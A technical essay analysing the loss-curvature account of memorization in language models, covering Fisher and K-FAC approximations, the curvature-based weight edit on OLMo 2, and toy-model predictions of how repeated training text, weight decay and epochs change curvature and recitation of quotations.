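# Repeated Training Text and the Curvature Account of Memorization

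## How averaged loss curvature is used to find memorized text

Large language models can reproduce parts of their training data word for word. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* gives the example of Llama 3.1 70B, which can generate nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from a prompt of a few words. Researchers usually call a passage of training text a memorized sequence if the model, given its opening, reproduces the continuation token for token (a token is a word or part of one).

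It is an open question where in a model's weights such text is stored. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, proposed an answer in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). They rank directions in the weights by how much the average loss over training text rises when the weights move along them, and they look for memorized text in the lowest-ranked directions. Their reasoning is that weights that serve one passage among millions barely affect the average. But much of the text on the web is repeated. A software licence or a cookie notice may occur many thousands of times, so the same reasoning seems to imply that the weights behind it should rank higher, closer to those that serve general abilities.

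### Loss curvature and the Fisher matrix

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss, which for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the actual next token. One setting of all the weights is a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are weights. Moving along a direction in that space changes many weights at once in fixed proportions. Near the end of training, the average loss has little slope, so a small step of length t along a direction u raises it by roughly ½t² times the loss curvature along u. A direction is called sharp if its curvature is large and flat if its curvature is close to zero.

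The complete table of second derivatives, the Hessian, has one entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with seven billion. Practitioners therefore work with substitutes, several of which Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*. The one that matters here is the Fisher matrix. For a training example x, one draws a next token y from the model's own predicted distribution, takes the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the weights, and forms the outer product of that gradient with itself. Averaging over the possible y gives a matrix Fₓ for the example. Averaging over all N examples gives the Fisher matrix:

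F = (1/N) Σₓ Fₓ

Along a direction u of unit length, the curvature in this matrix is

uᵀFu = (1/N) Σₓ E_y[(u · ∇ log p(y|x))²]

Aggregate curvature is the curvature of the loss averaged over examples, rather than of one example's loss. The eigenvectors of F are directions perpendicular to each other, and each one's eigenvalue is the aggregate curvature along it. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues sorted from high to low.

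Martens (2014) showed in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that for softmax cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, the Fisher matrix equals the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix. That matrix keeps the part of the Hessian that comes from the loss function and drops the part that comes from the network's own second derivatives. Unlike the Hessian, it cannot represent negative curvature.

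Drawing y from the model matters particularly for memorized text. Using the actual next token from the corpus instead gives the "empirical Fisher". *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) concludes that this quantity is not guaranteed to contain any useful second-order information. In a one-weight example from Martens, the loss is ½θ², so the true curvature is 1 everywhere, but the empirical Fisher is θ², which vanishes at the minimum. A memorized text is near such a minimum. The model has already learned its tokens, so the gradients at those tokens are small, and the empirical Fisher would make the text look flat for that reason alone. Sampling from the model reduces this problem but does not remove it. When the model assigns nearly all its probability to one token, the sample is nearly always that token, and Fₓ shrinks as well (in proportion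 to p(1 − p) when there are two possible tokens).

### K-FAC

In a modern language model, the Fisher matrix of even a single layer is too large to store. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced an approximation called K-FAC, originally to speed up training. For one prediction, the gradient with respect to a weight matrix W is the product gaᵀ, where a is the vector of activations that enters W and g is the gradient on its output side. K-FAC averages over the two parts separately to form an uncentred activation covariance A = E[aaᵀ] and an uncentred gradient covariance G = E[ggᵀ]. It then approximates the layer's Fisher matrix by the Kronecker product G ⊗ A, which multiplies every entry of G by every entry of A. If W has p rows and q columns, this requires storing p² + q² numbers instead of (pq)².

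Martens and Grosse call this "a major approximation", because the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. For the part of W that maps input direction v to output direction u, the exact aggregate curvature is the average of (u·g)²(v·a)² over the data, while K-FAC gives the average of (u·g)² multiplied by the average of (v·a)². The two agree when activations and gradients vary independently, but differ when the same few examples account for both averages, as one would expect for weights used for a single text.

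The factorization makes the spectrum easy to compute. If uᵢ is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λᵢ, and vⱼ is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μⱼ, then uᵢvⱼᵀ is an eigenvector of the whole approximation, with eigenvalue λᵢμⱼ. Each uᵢvⱼᵀ has the same shape as W, so it can serve as a component of W.

Merullo and colleagues applied K-FAC to OLMo 2, a family of language models whose pretraining data is public. They ran about 20 million tokens of OLMo training text through the model in sequences of 512 tokens and collected A and G for the matrices of the MLP blocks, the feed-forward part of each layer. They sampled the next tokens from the model's predictions, so the procedure needs no labels. A text's weight in the average depends on how often it appears in this sample, and a passage that occurs once in the entire corpus is most likely not in the sample.

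### The dilution argument

Earlier work had associated memorization with sharpness. If a model has stored one example exactly, a small change to the relevant weights disrupts recall and sharply raises the loss on that example. Merullo and colleagues accept this for single examples but argue that the opposite holds when curvature is averaged over many examples. The sharp directions differ between memorized examples, so each is nearly flat in the average. Directions that implement a mechanism common to many inputs have only moderate curvature on any one input, but they have it consistently, so it persists in the average. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) estimate that if the directions encoding particular samples are largely orthogonal, averaging over a dataset D multiplies the curvature along each by about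 1/|D|.

Suppose a dataset has a million sequences, and one direction has curvature 1,000 in the loss of a single sequence and none in the others. Its average curvature is 0.001. A second direction with curvature 1 on every sequence has an average of 1, so it ranks far above the first, even though it is a thousand times flatter for that single sequence.

Averaging divides the curvature of a memorized text by N. Merullo and colleagues write that the idiosyncratic directions "largely cancel in the average", but the terms of the Fisher sum cannot offset one another because each is a square and so is never negative, a property that Martens notes for the Gauss-Newton matrix. A text that occurs k times contributes its term k times, so if the curvature per copy stays the same, the aggregate curvature of its direction is k/N times the curvature of one copy, instead of 1/N. Cancellation would give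 no particular reason for a direction to become sharper with more copies.

The premise about single examples has weaker support than the argument suggests. Two of the main studies cited for it measured curvature with respect to the model's inputs, not its weights. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and consider the distinction unimportant for their point. They are right in one respect, because dilution does not require sharp examples. A direction that affects one text in a million will be flat on average whether its curvature for that text is moderate or high. Sharpness works against dilution, because a sharper text needs fewer copies to stand out. The number of copies needed therefore depends on curvature with respect to the weights, which those two studies did not measure.

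A flat direction may hold memorized text, but it may also have no function or support a precise but rarely needed computation. Merullo and colleagues raise this last possibility. They can test only the statistical claim that memorized text depends more on the flat end of the spectrum than other text does.

### Activation along the spectrum

Their first test projects the activations that enter a weight matrix onto the eigenvectors of A, sorts these eigenvectors into bands by curvature, and compares the size of the projections for memorized and ordinary ("clean") text. At the input to the MLP of layer 22 in OLMo 2 7B, projections onto the half of the eigenvectors with the lowest curvature are on average 23.1% larger for memorized text than for clean text. Projections onto the tenth with the highest curvature are 26% larger for clean text. In the bands between them, the difference shifts toward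 clean text as curvature rises.

This agrees with the dilution argument, but memorized text still passes through the top of the spectrum, only somewhat less strongly than clean text does. The test also leaves the gradients out of the projection, so it shows where the inputs of memorized text lie relative to the spectrum, but not how the loss on that text responds to a change in the weights.

### The curvature edit

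The second test removes the flat components and checks whether recitation stops. For one weight matrix W, the curvature edit proceeds as follows.

1. Compute the eigenvectors uᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ of G, and the eigenvectors vⱼ and eigenvalues μⱼ of A.
2. Rewrite W in these two bases. The coefficient Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ gives the strength with which W carries input direction vⱼ to output direction uᵢ.
3. Assign each pair (i, j) a curvature mass λᵢμⱼ. The size of Cᵢⱼ plays no part in this.
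4. Sort the pairs by curvature mass and keep them from the top down until they hold a chosen fraction of the total.
5. Set all other coefficients to zero and convert back to an ordinary weight matrix.

In the quadratic approximation, deleting one component raises the average loss by ½Cᵢⱼ²λᵢμⱼ, which is small when the curvature mass is small. If only one of N texts relied on the component, that text's loss rises by N times as much. An edit can therefore destroy recitation while barely raising the average loss. The estimate is only a guide, because curvature describes small changes to the weights and the edit makes a large one. Bernstein and colleagues point out this mismatch for projections of this kind.

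Merullo and colleagues edited the gate and up projections, the two matrices that take in the input of an MLP block, in layers 23 to 25 of the 32-layer OLMo 2 7B. They kept 60% of the curvature mass. Because the components are ranked by curvature mass, from highest to lowest, this retains at most 60% of them, and fewer the more steeply the spectrum falls. The edit keeps a repeated text's components if repetition has raised their curvature mass above the cut-off.

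To find memorized text, the researchers took windows from Dolma, the pretraining corpus, each with a 64-token prefix and a 48-token suffix (one passage of the paper reverses these lengths). They counted a window as memorized if the model's most likely token was correct at every position of the suffix. Of the resulting 1,000 sequences, they used half to choose the layers and the threshold, and the other half for testing. To check general language ability, they measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on separate clean text.

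| OLMo 2 7B | Exact recitation | Near-exact recitation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 100.0% | 19.04 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 8.8% | 22.84 |
| Truncated singular values | 3.0% | 6.8% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 11.0% | 23.59 |

"Near-exact" recitation can differ from the original suffix by up to a quarter of its length, measured by edit distance. In the 7B model, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, while perplexity rose 20%, from 19.04 to 22.84. In the 1B model, exact recitation fell from 98.5% to 2.8%, while perplexity rose from 23.19 to 26.53. BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that learns which individual weights to switch off, did slightly worse on the 7B model even though it was trained on a list of sequences to forget.

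The third row of the table complicates the curvature account. Truncating singular values, which discards the smallest components of a weight matrix's own decomposition without using data or loss, did marginally better than the curvature edit on all three measures in this test. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the large singular components may line up with the high-curvature directions, but they did not test this directly. Until somebody does, the fall in recitation is good evidence that one can remove memorized text without badly damaging the model, but weaker evidence that low aggregate curvature distinguishes memorized text.

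### The missing copy counts

Before the test, Merullo and colleagues "aggressively deduplicated" the memorized sequences so that templated code and comments with nearly identical suffixes would not inflate the results. This was sensible for measuring how broadly the edit works, but it does not show how often each remaining sequence occurred in training. A text that appears once in the test set may have thousands of copies in the corpus, and the paper gives no copy counts for these sequences. Its results on famous quotations, common and rare facts, and mislabelled images bear on repetition only indirectly. The headline figure is therefore an average over an unknown mixture of rare and much-repeated text, and it does not test the dilution argument in the cases where the number of copies should matter. About 17 of the 500 test sequences survived the edit, but it is unknown whether those had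 the most copies.

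## What the argument predicts when a text is repeated

Nobody appears to have measured how loss curvature changes with the number of times a text is repeated in a language model's training data, so any prediction has to start from the definition of the Fisher matrix. The steps below are inferences rather than published results, except where a source is named.

An own direction is a weight direction that helps the model predict one text and hardly affects the loss on any other. A shared direction affects the loss on many different texts.

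### The crossover

Suppose that n of the N training sequences are exact copies of one text, and that the model reproduces this text through an own direction. Let c_s be the curvature along that direction in the loss of a single copy. The direction's aggregate curvature is then (n/N)c_s. Now take a shared direction that a fraction f of all sequences use, with curvature c_g in the loss of each. Its aggregate curvature is f c_g. The two are equal when

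n = N f c_g / c_s

*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) puts the pretraining run of OLMo 2 7B at four trillion tokens, or about a billion sequences of 4,000 tokens each. In a run of that size, if 1% of the sequences use the shared direction, and the repeated text is a hundred times sharper along its own direction than a typical sequence is along the shared one, the crossover comes at 100,000 copies.

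The number of copies matters only as a share of the corpus, n/N, which in this example is one sequence in 10,000. A corpus ten times as large would therefore need ten times as many copies. The number needed also depends heavily on the sharpness ratio, which no one has measured. The text would need ten million copies if the sharpness were equal, but only a thousand if the ratio were 10,000.

There is also no single crossover, because shared directions differ in how widely the model uses them. Some may affect nearly every sequence, while others affect only text in one programming language. With the same sharpness ratio of 100, a text needs only ten copies to overtake a direction that a thousand of the billion sequences use (f = 10⁻⁶). Repetition should therefore move a text past the narrow shared directions at far lower copy counts than the broad ones. By the same reasoning, a text's own direction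 survives a curvature edit with a cut-off at c* only if n exceeds N c*/c_s.

The formula assumes exact copies and the exact Fisher matrix. A near-duplicate adds curvature only to the extent that it depends on the same direction as the original text. K-FAC averages activations and gradients separately, so it roughly squares the repeated text's share when that share is small.

The simple formula also assumes that c_s stays fixed while the model learns. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy problem in which this is exactly true. Each class i has its own weight wᵢ and a loss of ½wᵢ², and these losses are averaged in proportion to the class frequencies πᵢ. The Hessian is then a diagonal matrix with the frequencies as its entries. Because the second derivative of ½w² is 1 for every w, a class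 that is a thousand times as frequent has a thousand times the curvature throughout training. Under a squared loss, the simple formula would need little correction. But language models use cross-entropy, and its curvature depends on how well the model has already learned the text.

### Confident predictions flatten the loss

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, work out this dependence in an appendix. Consider two possible tokens, and let z be the score of the correct one relative to the other, so that its probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The second derivative of −log p with respect to z is p(1 − p). The Gauss-Newton curvature of one example's loss along a unit direction u is then

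p(1 − p)(u · ∇z)²

The squared term measures how strongly a step along u moves the score. The factor in front, p(1 − p), depends only on the model's confidence. It is 0.25 when p is one half, about 0.01 when p is 0.99, and about 0.0001 when p is 0.9999. With a full vocabulary, a matrix replaces p(1 − p), and its entries also go to zero as one token's probability approaches one.

Cohen and colleagues checked which of the two factors dominates by training a network to tell aeroplanes from cars in the CIFAR-10 image dataset. They averaged the outer products of ∇z over the examples, without the confidence factor, and the largest eigenvalue of this matrix rose throughout training. When they included the confidence factor, the largest eigenvalue fell near the end, as did the Hessian's. The loss therefore became flatter late in training even though the scores had become more sensitive to the weights.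 The same happened with all ten image classes.

*Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) derives the limit of this effect, in which the entire cross-entropy Hessian vanishes at the optimum as the loss on the individual training samples goes to zero. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for feed-forward networks. It explains that larger weights do not offset the loss of curvature, because the curvature contains an exponential that shrinks faster than any polynomial in the weights can grow.

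Both results concern networks that fit their whole training set, which a language model does not do. Most text has many plausible continuations, so the model stays uncertain about most tokens however long it trains. Kalra and colleagues give indirect evidence on this point by measuring critical sharpness, which is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next optimizer step would raise the loss. In OLMo 2 7B, critical sharpness dropped early and then kept rising through pretraining and a further 50 billion tokens of mid-training. They had expected a rise because the learning rate was falling. Still, aggregate curvature does not vanish in a real language model.

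Extra copies of a text make the model more confident about it and lower c_s. There is no reason to expect c_g to fall as well, because it comes from text the model is still uncertain about. The true crossover should therefore come later than the simple formula predicts.

How much later depends on how confident the model is about memorized text, and exact recitation is a weak guide to that. Merullo and colleagues' test requires only that each correct token be the most likely one, which can happen with p well below 1. *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (2020) points out more generally that zero training error does not imply zero loss. Its example is an image classifier with 100% training accuracy, a loss of about 10⁻³ and a Hessian that had not vanished. The confidence factor can also vary widely within one memorized passage. It is 0.24 for a token with p = 0.6 and 0.001 for a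 token with p = 0.999. If the scores are similarly sensitive, most of the passage's curvature comes from its few least certain tokens, perhaps the first word of a new sentence. Those are also the tokens whose predictions further copies can improve most.

### How frequency enters the Hessian

The closest published result on frequency and curvature together is again from Kunstner and colleagues. Their subject is why Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, does so much better than plain gradient descent on language. They analyse a linear model with a softmax output, in which each class k has its own row of weights. Once the model assigns the samples of class k to that class with probability p, the block of the Hessian for that row is

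p(1 − p) πₖ Hₖ + O(1/c)

where πₖ is the frequency of the class, Hₖ is the average outer product of its inputs, and c is the number of classes. The block contains both the share from the simple formula and the confidence factor.

At initialization, the model gives every class the probability 1/c, and the Hessian blocks are identical for rare and common classes. Class frequency begins to affect the blocks as the model learns, because the curvature of a class's weights comes from the samples that the model assigns to it. Kunstner and colleagues tested this on synthetic data in which the k-th most common class had a frequency proportional to 1/k. When they trained with Adam, the size of the Hessian blocks was unrelated to class frequency at first and became correlated with it during training. The rarest classes deviated somewhat from this trend because Adam had fitted them faster, which brought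 their p closer to 1. A similar pattern appeared in the last layer of deep networks.

This measurement relates curvature to class frequency, which is different from the number of copies of a text. A common token follows thousands of different contexts, all of which use the same output weights. The paper shows that if all the samples are nearly perpendicular to one another, gradient descent learns each one separately, and class frequency no longer affects how fast it learns them.

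Their main theorem, however, covers a case that fits exact copies very well, in which all samples in a class are identical and samples from different classes are perpendicular. Each class then amounts to one text with πₖN copies. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the loss on class k after training time t is of the order of 1/(πₖt), so a text with more copies reaches a low loss sooner.

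Kunstner and colleagues do not derive the curvature, but it follows easily from their result. When the loss is small, −log p is nearly equal to 1 − p, so p(1 − p), like the loss, is of the order of 1/(πₖt). Multiplying by the share πₖ gives an aggregate curvature of the order of 1/t, which does not depend on the share. A text with ten thousand copies contributes ten thousand terms to the average, but each is about ten thousand times smaller than the term for a text that appears once.

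### A model with one weight

A model with a single weight shows when this cancellation sets in and what prevents it. Let w be the strength of an own direction and also the score z of the correct token, again with two possible tokens. The n copies contribute (n/N)log(1 + e^(−w)) to the average loss, and their aggregate curvature is (n/N)p(1 − p). If w starts at zero, gradient flow has the exact solution

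w + e^w = 1 + nt/N

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. While nt/N is small, the model has barely learned the text, p is close to one half, and the curvature is about n/(4N). In this phase it is proportional to the number of copies, as in the simple formula. Once nt/N is large, e^w is close to nt/N and the curvature approaches 1/t. With a million sequences and t = 10⁸, a text that occurs once has a curvature of 1.02 × 10⁻⁸ and a text that occurs 10,000 times has 1.00 × 10⁻⁸. The repeated text is very slightly the flatter of the two.

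This result depends on the optimizer. Kunstner and colleagues also analyse sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam that takes steps of the same size however small the gradient is. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on frequency. The model becomes confident on all texts at the same pace, so the factor p(1 − p) is the same for each, and a text's aggregate curvature stays proportional to its share even as it shrinks towards zero. The curvature for the 10,000-copy text would remain ten thousand times that for a text that appears once. Kunstner and colleagues describe the setting as oversimplified and biased towards sign descent.

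In practice, Adam is more sensitive to frequency than this. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) reports on a small language model trained on synthetic data with known probabilities. With β₂ = 0.95 (β₂ sets how slowly the optimizer forgets past gradient sizes), training with Adam gave rare tokens on average about a fifteenth of the probability that their frequency warranted, and training with AdamW, its variant with weight decay, gave them about a tenth. With β₂ = 0.999, the bias was too small to detect. The paper tested rare tokens in general, not memorized passages. If the same bias affects rare passages, the model stays less certain of them than of repeated ones, and the curvature of a well-learned text rises less than in proportion to its number of copies. A reasonable guess for Adam is somewhere between the two extremes.

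Numerical precision also limits the argument. In the one-weight model, w grows only as the logarithm of training time, in line with the classical theory for training without regularization. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) note that the weights and scores of actual networks often grow much faster, which they attribute to rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct score leads the others by about 16, the computed gradient for the correct class is exactly zero, while small gradients for the wrong classes remain and push the weights in a consistent direction. In the one-weight model, a lead of 16 corresponds to nt/N of about nine million, so the most repeated texts would reach it first. Beyond that point, the 1/t rule has no basis, and the measured curvature of such a text would be close to zero.

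### Weight decay

Developers usually train large models with weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, and this changes the outcome again. Add it to the one-weight model with strength γ, so that training minimizes

(n/N)log(1 + e^(−w)) + (γ/2)w²

At the minimum the pull of the copies balances the pull of the penalty, which gives (n/N)(1 − p) = γw. Multiplying both sides by p turns the left side into the aggregate curvature of the text:

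(n/N)p(1 − p) = γwp

When a text is well learned, p is close to 1, so the curvature is about γw, and w grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of copies. The table gives this curvature for a million sequences and γ = 10⁻⁷, leaving out the constant γ that the penalty adds to the curvature of every direction.

| Copies | w | p | Curvature per copy, p(1 − p) | Aggregate curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
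| 1 | 1.6 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 5.2 | 0.995 | 0.0052 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10,000 | 9.3 | 0.9999 | 0.000093 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

Ten thousand times as many copies buy about seven times the curvature.

The linear phase still exists, but only for texts whose share is small compared with γ. In a corpus of a billion sequences with the same weight decay, one copy gives a curvature of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, ten copies give 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ and a hundred give 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, so curvature grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. The penalty keeps these texts near p = 0.5, and the model has hardly learned them. Growth slows beyond about a hundred copies: a thousand give 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, and a hundred thousand give only 5.2 × 10⁻⁷. In this model, then, repetition affects curvature mainly before a text is memorized.

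This has a large effect on the crossover. If a shared direction is used by 1% of sequences and its curvature on each is a hundredth of 0.25, the maximum for a single copy, its aggregate curvature is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. By the simple formula, a text matches that when it makes up one in 10,000 sequences. In the model with weight decay, the same text has a curvature of only 5.2 × 10⁻⁷, almost fifty times lower than the shared direction's. Even if the text made up the entire corpus, its curvature would reach only about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, so it can never match the shared direction. Making the score more sensitive to the text's direction would barely change this. If a unit step moves the score by a instead of 1, the aggregate curvature is still γp times the score, and a enters only through a logarithm.

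The reason is that different things stop a weight from growing along the two kinds of direction. Along an own direction, no other text's gradient opposes the growth, so the weight grows until the model is nearly certain and only the penalty limits it. Along a shared direction, some texts push the weight up and others push it down. Their gradients can cancel while the model is still uncertain about every one of them, but their terms in the Fisher matrix cannot cancel. A shared direction, unlike an own direction, can therefore stay sharp at the end of training.

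It is hard to say how far this carries over to a real model, because the value of γ is only illustrative, AdamW applies weight decay differently from a plain penalty, and a large model may stop training long before it reaches the balance point. One feature of the toy model does have empirical support. Raising γ tenfold raises the loss on the single-copy text from 0.18 to 0.51, but raises the loss on the 10,000-copy text only from 0.0001 to 0.0007. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) describes the same asymmetry for tokens. Its experiments trained versions of Apple's 270-million-parameter OpenELM model on film reviews with different amounts of weight decay. Stronger decay clearly raised the loss on infrequent tokens and left frequent ones largely unaffected, so the average loss reflected little of the damage.

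In the toy model, the tenfold increase in γ also raises the ratio between the two texts' curvatures from seven to thirty. An experiment on copy counts would therefore benefit from varying weight decay too.

### Copies and epochs

Training for more epochs, or passes through the training data, affects the Fisher matrix differently from adding copies of one text. The matrix is an average over the training sequences. Repeating the whole dataset E times turns n copies of a text among N sequences into En copies among EN, so the text's share of the average remains n/N. Extra epochs can therefore change curvature only by changing the weights, whereas extra copies of one text also change the average directly by increasing that text's share.

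Suppose we train the one-weight model without weight decay in two runs. The first makes a single pass over data containing 100 copies of a text, and the second makes 100 passes over data containing one copy. The model sees the text equally often in both runs. The exact solution depends only on the product nt/N, which is equal in the two runs, so w and p are also equal and the two models recite the text equally well. But the aggregate curvature is a hundred times higher in the first run, because the text makes up a hundred times the share of the data.

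| | Text barely learned | Long training, no weight decay | Long training, with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| More copies | Rises in proportion | No change | Rises about logarithmically |
| More epochs | Little change | Falls as 1/t | No change |

Repeating the whole dataset does not move a memorized text up the spectrum in any of these cases. An experiment that substitutes epochs for copies therefore tests a different prediction. The table assumes gradient flow. With an optimizer closer to sign descent, the middle column would show a rise in proportion to the number of copies.

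The two kinds of repetition also affect general performance differently. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text in which 10% of the tokens came from repeated documents. They kept that share fixed and varied the pool of repeated documents, from a large pool with few repeats to a small one with thousands. Loss on held-out text was highest between these extremes. For the largest model, it peaked at about 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million tokens, where the model did only as well as one trained without repetition on two-thirds of the computation. They contrast this with earlier work in which repeating the entire corpus for up to about four epochs did almost no harm.

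The researchers did not measure curvature, and a good part of the contrast may come from the number of repeats, which was far higher in their worst case. They explain the result as a statistical trade-off in which a model of limited capacity fits the repeated documents at the expense of everything else. They also reproduce the peak in a linear regression with duplicated samples, so it is not specific to language models. The design would still suit a test of the predictions above, because it holds the total amount of repeated text constant and changes only each document's share of it.

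### An own direction or shared storage

We have assumed so far that the repeated text has its own direction. Repetition moving text "towards high curvature" can also mean that the model comes to reproduce the text through directions it uses for many other texts, which we will call shared storage. If the text has its own direction with high aggregate curvature, one can in principle delete the text without harming anything else, although an edit that removes only flat directions will miss it. With shared storage, there may be no way to delete the text without harming something else.

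Aggregate curvature cannot distinguish a direction specific to one repeated text from a direction shared by many texts. Ten thousand copies of one text, each with curvature 1 along some direction, contribute exactly as much to the Fisher matrix as ten thousand different texts with curvature 1 each. Removing the direction and measuring the loss on unrelated text would distinguish the two cases. The direction is specific to the repeated text if only that text's loss rises, and shared if the loss on unrelated text rises as well.

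A check that needs less compute would be to calculate the Fisher matrix twice, once on a sample with all the copies and once with only one. A direction specific to the repeated text should lose nearly all its curvature in the single-copy sample, while a direction shared with other texts should keep most of it. Relative critical sharpness, which Kalra and colleagues used to study how training on mathematics disturbs general web text in OLMo 2 7B, might also help. It measures how far the weights can move along an update computed from one set of texts before the loss on another set rises. Computing the update from the repeated text and the loss on unrelated text could indicate whether the two depend on common directions.

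Averaging supports only the first meaning. Extra copies of a text raise the curvature of the direction it already uses, but averaging does not move the text to another direction. If repetition led to shared storage, something else in how the model learns would have to cause it.

The one-weight model suggests a possible cause. Other texts can take the place of weight decay if their combined loss is lowest at w = 0, with curvature κ along the direction. The equations are then the same, with κ in place of γ. To keep the correct token at a probability of 0.88 (w = 2), the repeated text must make up about 17κ of the corpus. In a corpus of a billion sequences, that means 17 copies if κ is 10⁻⁹ and about 17,000 if κ is 10⁻⁶. A rare text can stay memorized only in directions that are almost flat for all other texts, since training on those texts would erase it from any sharper one. A much-repeated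 text can also stay memorized in directions that other texts use. Repetition would then make shared storage possible but not necessary, because the model could still use a separate direction if one were available.

Some evidence points to this kind of resistance. Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied memorized sequences in Pythia, a family of open language models. They found that duplicated sequences were misaligned with the other influences on training, which made the model forget them, and they say this is why such sequences need more copies. Other texts could not erase a sequence stored in a direction that no other text affected, so the finding counts against the assumption behind the crossover formula. It does not establish that the directions have high aggregate curvature, because a direction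 in which a few thousand other texts opposed the sequence would produce the same forgetting and still rank near the bottom of the curvature spectrum.

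## Famous quotations in OLMo 2 after the flat weight directions are removed

If repetition protects a text from the curvature edit, it should protect famous quotations. A line from Shakespeare or a president's speech appears on quotation sites, in school essays and in many books, usually with the same wording. Language models tend to know such lines well. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that several models have memorized exact quotations from the King James Bible, a 1962 speech by Malcolm X and Barack Obama's 2004 convention address.

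Merullo and colleagues tested quotations to see whether their edit also suppresses memorized text that wasn't used to choose its settings. They took quotations of at least nine tokens, gave the model all but the last eight, and had it continue with its most likely token at each step. They counted a quotation as memorized if all eight tokens matched. The test set for the 7B model had 512 quotations. For the 1B model, they report 650 in one sentence and 664 in another.

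The unedited models recited 98% or more of both kinds of text. The table shows how much they still recited after each of three edits. The last two columns give the average edit distance, which is the number of token changes needed to turn the output into the original, divided by the original's length.

| Model and edit | Pretraining text, exact | Quotations, exact | Quotations, near-exact | Distance, pretraining text | Distance, quotations |
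|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 23.8% | 0.704 | 0.625 |
| 7B, truncated singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 30.4% | 0.754 | 0.560 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 0.860 | 0.180 |
| 1B, curvature edit | 2.8% | 27.7% | 39.9% | 0.761 | 0.470 |
| 1B, truncated singular values | 3.2% | 39.6% | 48.5% | 0.781 | 0.401 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 66.0% | 0.900 | 0.250 |

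After the curvature edit, the 7B model still reproduced about 82 of the 512 quotations exactly. That is nearly five times the rate for pretraining text, and in the 1B model the ratio is about ten. The gap is far too large to be due to chance with samples of this size.

### Did copies raise the quotations' curvature?

The dilution argument offers a ready explanation: the quotations' many copies have lifted some of their directions above the edit's cut-off.

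The other two edits make this explanation less convincing. Truncating singular values ignores the loss, yet it leaves a similar gap between quotations and pretraining text. If repetition had raised the quotations' curvature, the curvature edit should preserve more of them than an edit that ignores curvature. It preserved slightly fewer in the 7B model (16.1% against 17.5%, a difference within sampling error) and clearly fewer in the 1B model (27.7% against 39.6%). The comparison is imperfect because the singular-value edit of the 7B model worked mainly on layer 21 instead of layers 23 to 25, and because the large singular components may happen to line up with the high-curvature directions. Still, these figures give no specific support to the curvature explanation.

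BalancedSubnet has the largest gap in the 7B model, with 6.0% of pretraining text and 60.0% of quotations surviving, probably because what it learned from its list of pretraining sequences does not transfer well to other text.

Extra copies could also protect a quotation without raising its curvature. They widen the gap between each correct token's score and the scores of competing tokens. In the toy model with weight decay, this gap grows from 1.6 with one copy to 9.3 with 10,000. An edit that reduced both gaps by 5 would destroy recall of the single-copy text but not of the text with 10,000 copies. This requires the edit to damage recall only partly, which would happen if recall depended on several directions and the edit left some of them in place. A wider gap would protect against any kind of edit, which fits the table better than the curvature explanation does.

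### Eight tokens against forty-eight

A simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on repeated copies, is that the quotation test is shorter. A quotation passes if eight tokens are right, but a pretraining sequence needs 48. Suppose that each token survives the edit independently with the same probability. In the 7B model, the 16.1% survival rate for quotations then implies a probability of about 0.80 per token (0.80⁸ ≈ 0.16), and the 3.4% rate for pretraining sequences implies about 0.93. In the 1B model, the corresponding figures are 0.85 and 0.93.

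By this measure, quotations are more fragile than pretraining text. At a probability of 0.93 per token, about 57% of the pretraining sequences would have passed an eight-token test, compared with 16.1% of the quotations. If the pretraining suffix had 64 tokens instead of 48, as Merullo and colleagues describe in their experimental setup, the probability per token would be 0.95 and the gap would be wider.

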